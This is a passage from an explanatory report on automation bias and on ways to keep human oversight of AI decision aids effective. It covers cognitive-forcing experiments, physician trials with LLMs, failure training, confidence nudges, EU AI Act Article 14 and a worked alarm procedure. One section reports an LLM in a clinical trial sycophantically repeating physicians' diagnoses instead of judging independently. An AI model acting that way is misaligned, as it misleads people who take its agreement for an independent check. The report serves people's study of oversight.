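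The list of entry conditions is the most promising part because it lets an operator check the plant's readings against written criteria that don't come from the AI. But if the AI and the entry conditions rely on the same faulty sensor, the check can make a wrong diagnosis look confirmed. Cho and Lee include the sensor warnings partly because faulty instruments can disrupt diagnostic models. Those warnings appear only when the software detects a fault, so an operator who sees none may assume the sensors are working.

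Cho and Lee describe the interface as presenting candidate diagnoses instead of a single confirmed one, but the operator initially sees only one and has to click to see the rest. According to Wickens's model of attention, even a small effort makes people less likely to look, particularly when the first answer is usually right. Showing the second candidate from the start, along with the reading that would best distinguish it from the first, would remove that effort but make the screen more crowded.

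The researchers have not yet tested the interface with operators. They plan to connect it to a plant simulator and measure situation awareness, response time and diagnostic accuracy. They would also have to include wrong diagnoses to find out whether the layout prevents over-reliance, as in the joint tests of people and AI that Morey and colleagues propose.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

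In a judgement-first procedure, a person records an answer before seeing the advice, then decides whether to change it. This is one form of cognitive forcing, which is any step that makes people think about a problem before they accept an answer. Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms in 2021. Some participants had to answer before they saw the AI's suggestion, some had to click a button to see it, and some waited 30 seconds while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.

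Participants had to look at a photograph of a meal, find the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and choose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar flavour. The researchers analysed data from 199 people recruited online. They simulated the AI and made it miss the main source of carbohydrate in a quarter of the meals and suggest replacing something else. The table gives the results for finding the ingredient with the most carbohydrate.

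| Result | No AI | Suggestion and explanation shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI's wrong choice | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient over all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, forcing recovered a little under half of the accuracy that people lost by seeing its suggestion. Over all meals it made no difference, so participants must have done slightly worse with forcing when the AI was right. A rough estimate from the averages in the table is that they found the right ingredient in about 67% of those meals, compared with 72% when the suggestion appeared at once. Forcing is worth using where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one.

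The three forms of forcing did not differ significantly, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer a written first answer to a 30-second wait. Some participants without forcing also saw the AI's confidence as a percentage whenever it was uncertain. They did no better than those who saw only its explanation, which is a reason not to rely on a stated probability alone.

Participants found the forcing designs more complex than an immediate suggestion. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, although those differences could be due to chance. People tended to catch the fewest AI errors with the designs they trusted and liked most. A company that chose a design by asking its staff which they preferred could therefore end up with a less safe one.

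The dislike of forcing was clearest among people who said they enjoyed demanding mental work. Buçinca and colleagues report that these people also benefited most, and worry that forcing could widen the gap between them and everyone else. The evidence for a wider gap is weaker than this concern suggests. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the share who found the right ingredient from 8% to 29% among people who enjoyed such work and from 9% to 26% among the others. The groups differed more in whether they also chose the best replacement, but hardly anyone did so when the AI was wrong.

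### What later tests of the order found

Physicians might gain more from thinking before they see the advice than people judging photographs of meals, because they have more knowledge to draw on. Later tests with medical tasks, though not exact repeats of Buçinca's experiment, also had mixed results. In Xu's dermatology study, people made more mistakes when they saw wrong advice before judging the case themselves, but the order didn't change their overall accuracy.

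Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, compared two orders of using AI with 70 US physicians and a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to work as a collaborator. In one group, the physician saw the model's diagnoses first. In the other, the physician completed the case and then pasted the answers into the model. The model could then summarize where it and the physician agreed and disagreed, and critique each diagnosis.

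Physicians who saw the model's advice first scored 85%. Those who gave their own judgement first scored 75% before seeing the advice and 82% after. The three-point difference between the final scores could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 7.6 points), and the trial was too small to reliably detect a difference under about ten points. On the final diagnosis and next steps, the advice-first group scored 8.9 points higher, a statistically significant difference. The researchers planted no errors in the advice, and the model alone scored about as well as the physicians who used it. Under those conditions physicians gain by deferring to the model, so the trial can't show which order would better protect patients from wrong advice.

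In the trial, the model did not always make its own assessment, although the researchers had told it to disregard the physician's. Older decision aids did not have this problem. In a sample of 29 cases from each group, the model's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the physician had answered first, and in 3% when the model had answered first.

A physician who thinks a case through carefully and then pastes the result into an LLM may therefore get the same judgement back through sycophancy, and mistake the agreement for an independent check. The remedy is to record the first judgement where the model can't read it, and to show it to the model only after it has answered.

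Having people give their own judgement before they see the advice also takes time. Everett and colleagues recorded an average of 688 seconds per case with judgement first and 631 with advice first. The difference could be due to chance, but it was larger and statistically significant after they excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions. An extra minute matters little in a clinic, but in a control room where several alarms sound at once, operators would soon type anything just to see the advice.

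### Practising with an aid that fails

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey (2008) tested whether people check a diagnostic aid more after seeing it fail. They used an earlier version of the life-support simulation with 24 participants. During training, both groups learned that the aid could make mistakes, but only one group experienced some of them. When both groups later worked with the aid, the group that had experienced mistakes checked more of the information needed to verify the aid's diagnoses.

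Exposing trainees to automation failures did not reliably stop them from following a wrong diagnosis, and the researchers concluded that exposure might not be enough to prevent such errors of commission. This may be because practice with failures can make people check readings more often without making them take in what they see. In the later life-support experiments, many participants who followed wrong advice had opened every necessary reading. An exercise might work better if trainees had to state each reading and whether it fitted the diagnosis, although Bahner's experiment did not test this.

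In *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a review of research from several industries, Stein (2026) concludes that training reduces pilots' automation bias more when it includes deliberate automation failures than when instructors only warn that failures are possible. However, it doesn't eliminate the bias.

Practice with failures becomes more important as an aid improves, because operators see fewer real ones. An operator who receives five diagnoses a week, of which one in 200 is wrong, will see a wrong diagnosis about once every nine months. Adding one simulated failure a month would raise the total to more than 13 a year. This requires simulator time and someone to write plausible errors. Some sessions should contain no failures, because if every exercise contains exactly one, operators will learn to look for failures during exercises and relax at work.

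### Telling people about errors or about their responsibility

Warnings cost much less than simulator sessions. In *Check the box!* (2023), Kupfer, Prassl and colleagues tested two kinds of warning in an experiment where participants used an AI dashboard to choose suitable job applicants. All participants received general information about the system. Some were also told that it could make errors, and others that they were responsible for the decision.

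Participants who were warned about possible errors checked the dashboard's information more thoroughly, but those who were told about their responsibility did not. More thorough checking was correlated with better choices of applicant, though this may be because careful people both check more and choose better. The error warning clearly affected how thoroughly participants checked and how good they thought their decisions were, but it is less certain that it improved those decisions.

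The failure of the responsibility message is consistent with Mosier's experiment, in which holding pilots accountable had no significant effect. Stein nevertheless recommends accountability as a safeguard, citing findings that people who feel personally accountable make fewer errors. However, a manager can't easily make someone feel accountable just by assigning them responsibility.

The students in Skitka's and Manzey's experiments had all been warned that the aid could make errors, and many still followed its wrong advice. A general warning gives people no reason to doubt one case more than another. It would be more useful to tell people the conditions in which the aid fails, such as faint cancers or a particular type of sensor fault, if anyone has collected that information.

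### A second reviewer

Adding a second reviewer may not prevent over-reliance, because that person may trust the same advice or assume that the first reviewer has checked it. Stein cites an experiment in which teams responded no better than individuals to problems that the automation had failed to flag.

A second reviewer catches more errors when they work independently of the first. Suppose two people each miss 20% of an aid's errors. If their misses are independent, they will both miss 4% of the errors. If the second person accepts whatever the first has approved, they will both miss 20%, despite twice the labour. An employer can keep the reviews separate by giving the second person the raw evidence and withholding both the aid's answer and the colleague's conclusion. This is practical for a few serious decisions but takes too long to do for every alarm.

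Stein is mainly concerned with nuclear regulators, who may take months over a review and so have time for this. But staff who read an AI's summary of every application may gradually lose the ability to review one without it. Stein proposes regular exercises in which reviewers work without the AI, which also let an organisation measure whether its staff could still catch the AI's mistakes.

### The traffic-light trial

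Most of these measures apply equally to all of an aid's advice. In the later of their two trials, Qazi and colleagues tried to direct physicians' attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Seventy-two physicians with AI training diagnosed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 for each. The researchers had planted clinically significant errors in three of the six recommendations.

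Half the physicians saw only the recommendations. The others also received a two-part nudge, a change in presentation that leaves people free to choose. The top of the panel showed how accurate ChatGPT had been on standard medical tests, and a numerical accuracy rating and a coloured light appeared beside each recommendation.

Three LLMs set the rating and the colour. According to the trial's registration, Qazi and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 how confident they were in the recommendation and took the average:

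- Red meant that the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy.
- Orange meant that it was above that level but below 100%.
- Green meant that all three models were 100% confident. Even then, a standard safety warning stayed on the screen.

Reviewers blinded to group scored each physician's reasoning. The group with the nudge scored 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). If the nudge made no difference on the three sound recommendations, it raised scores on the three flawed ones by an average of about 15 points. In the team's earlier trial, planted errors lowered the average score by 14 points, so a gain of 7.6 would reverse about half of that drop. The comparison is rough because the two trials used different physicians and versions of ChatGPT.

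This is the most direct evidence that a simple change to the display can reduce the harm from wrong LLM advice. The true effect could still be small, since the confidence interval starts at 1.4 points. The trial also tested both parts of the nudge together, so the gain may have come from the coloured lights, the reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy, or both. An average over all six cases can't show whether red lights led physicians to reject some good advice. The nudge would require three more model queries for each recommendation, which would cost little compared with a physician's time.

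### When the confidence signal is wrong

A warning light that fails to turn red for a wrong recommendation can do more harm than no light, because it reassures the physician. Suppose a physician catches 60% of wrong recommendations without a light, 90% when the light turns red, and 40% when it shows any other colour. Whether the light helps then depends on the share of wrong recommendations that turn it red.

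| Share of errors that turn the light red | Share of errors the physician catches |
|---|---|
| No light | 60% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 40% | 60% |
| 20% | 50% |

These figures are invented, but physicians do respond strongly to reassurance. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, a source that seemed to support the LLM's answer acted much like a green light. When physicians thought at least one source supported the answer, they adopted 77% of correct recommendations that contradicted their own judgment, compared with 34% when they thought none did. As described earlier, they were also much less likely to resist wrong answers that seemed to have support. Both findings are only associations.

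Planted errors are also an easy test of a confidence signal. When a researcher inserts a mistake into a sound recommendation, it is probably one that other LLMs would not have made, and they can readily criticise it. An LLM's own mistakes may be harder for them to detect, because models trained on similar text can share the same gap in knowledge. One of the three models rating the advice had also produced the original recommendations. A hospital should therefore measure how often the light turns red on the model's own errors. In the example above, the light would have to flag more than 40% of them to be worth having.

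A light that is often red beside good advice also does harm, because physicians will either reject that advice or learn to ignore the red light.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include systems that screen job applicants and many that diagnose patients. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system.

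The article names automation bias and requires providers to enable the people in charge to remain aware that they may tend to rely automatically, or too much, on the system's output, especially when it gives recommendations for human decisions. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

Making operators aware of automation bias is one of the weaker measures in the experiments. If a provider mentions the bias in a manual but supplies a display that makes checking difficult, the mention will probably do little for safety. Regulators and courts would have to decide whether this approach satisfies the law. Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires more than awareness when a system identifies someone remotely, for example from a camera image of their face. At least two people must separately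 confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law gives people a right not to be subject to certain important decisions made solely by automated means. Kupfer and colleagues argue that a recruiter who passively approves a system's ranking isn't providing real oversight, which requires active checking. An auditor can't tell from a log of approvals whether the recruiter checked the rankings, but could learn more by inserting known errors and counting how many the recruiter catches.

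Under the original AI Act, Article 14 was to apply to most high-risk uses, including recruitment, from 2 August 2026. For AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices, it was to apply from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. Because guidance written in 2024 predates this proposal, providers should take the date from the current consolidated text of the Act.

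### A worked response to one alarm

Suppose the storage tank from the Bayes' rule example contains a solvent, and its low-level alarm sounds. The starting probabilities are the same, and the plant's diagnostic aid will again suggest a leak. The procedure below combines the measures with the most support, but a plant would have to test the combination on its own operators.

1. The operator takes any step that is safe whatever the cause, which here means stopping the transfer of solvent out of the tank. For alarms where seconds count, the plant has a written command, and the operator follows that instead of the remaining steps.
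2. The screen shows the level, how fast it is falling and which sensor measured it. The diagnosis stays hidden for up to 30 seconds while the operator enters two possible causes. The aid cannot read this entry. The operator enters "sensor fault" and "leak".
3. The aid's diagnosis appears with its record and its sources: "leak" has proved right in 62% of past cases, and the aid used only the level sensor. The next most likely cause, a sensor fault, appears beside it.
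4. The operator chooses an instrument that the aid did not use and enters what it should show if the advice is right. With a leak, the separate float gauge should usually be low.
5. The operator reads the gauge and enters the value. It is normal, which lowers the probability of a leak to 28% and raises that of a sensor fault to 63%.
6. Because the reading contradicts the advice, the operator asks a colleague at the tank to describe what is there, without mentioning either diagnosis. The colleague reports dry ground.
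7. The operator records a sensor fault as the working diagnosis and sets a condition for reopening it, such as any fall in the float gauge over the next 20 minutes.

The sixth step matters because a 28% chance of a solvent leak is too high to ignore. The float gauge might miss a slow leak, and so might someone looking at the ground. Suppose the ground would be dry in 30% of the leaks that the gauge missed, and always dry with the other causes. The colleague's report of dry ground then lowers the probability of a leak to about 10%, which is still high enough to justify the condition in the last step.

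The gauge reading in the fifth step is easily worth the time it takes. The aid's suggestion of a leak is wrong 38% of the time, and the gauge reads normal in 82% of those cases. If acting on a false leak means four hours of unnecessary work, the check saves about 76 minutes on average and takes perhaps one. If the aid were wrong only once in 1,000 times and an error wasted ten minutes, the check would take more time than it saved, and the plant could reasonably drop it.

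The delay in the second step is based on Buçinca's experiment, and the separate display of the tank's condition is based on the work on icing. Having operators enter the expected value and then the actual one is meant to prevent the error made by the students who opened the right reading but remembered the wrong number. This measure has less direct support, but it makes it harder to look at a gauge without taking in the result.

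Operators will resent seven steps for a nuisance alarm, so the plant should use the full procedure only for alarms where a wrong response is expensive or dangerous. It can test the procedure in monthly simulator sessions, some with a wrong diagnosis and some without, and count both the errors that operators catch and the good advice they reject. If an operator types the same two causes in the second step for every alarm, that step has become a formality and the plant should change it.
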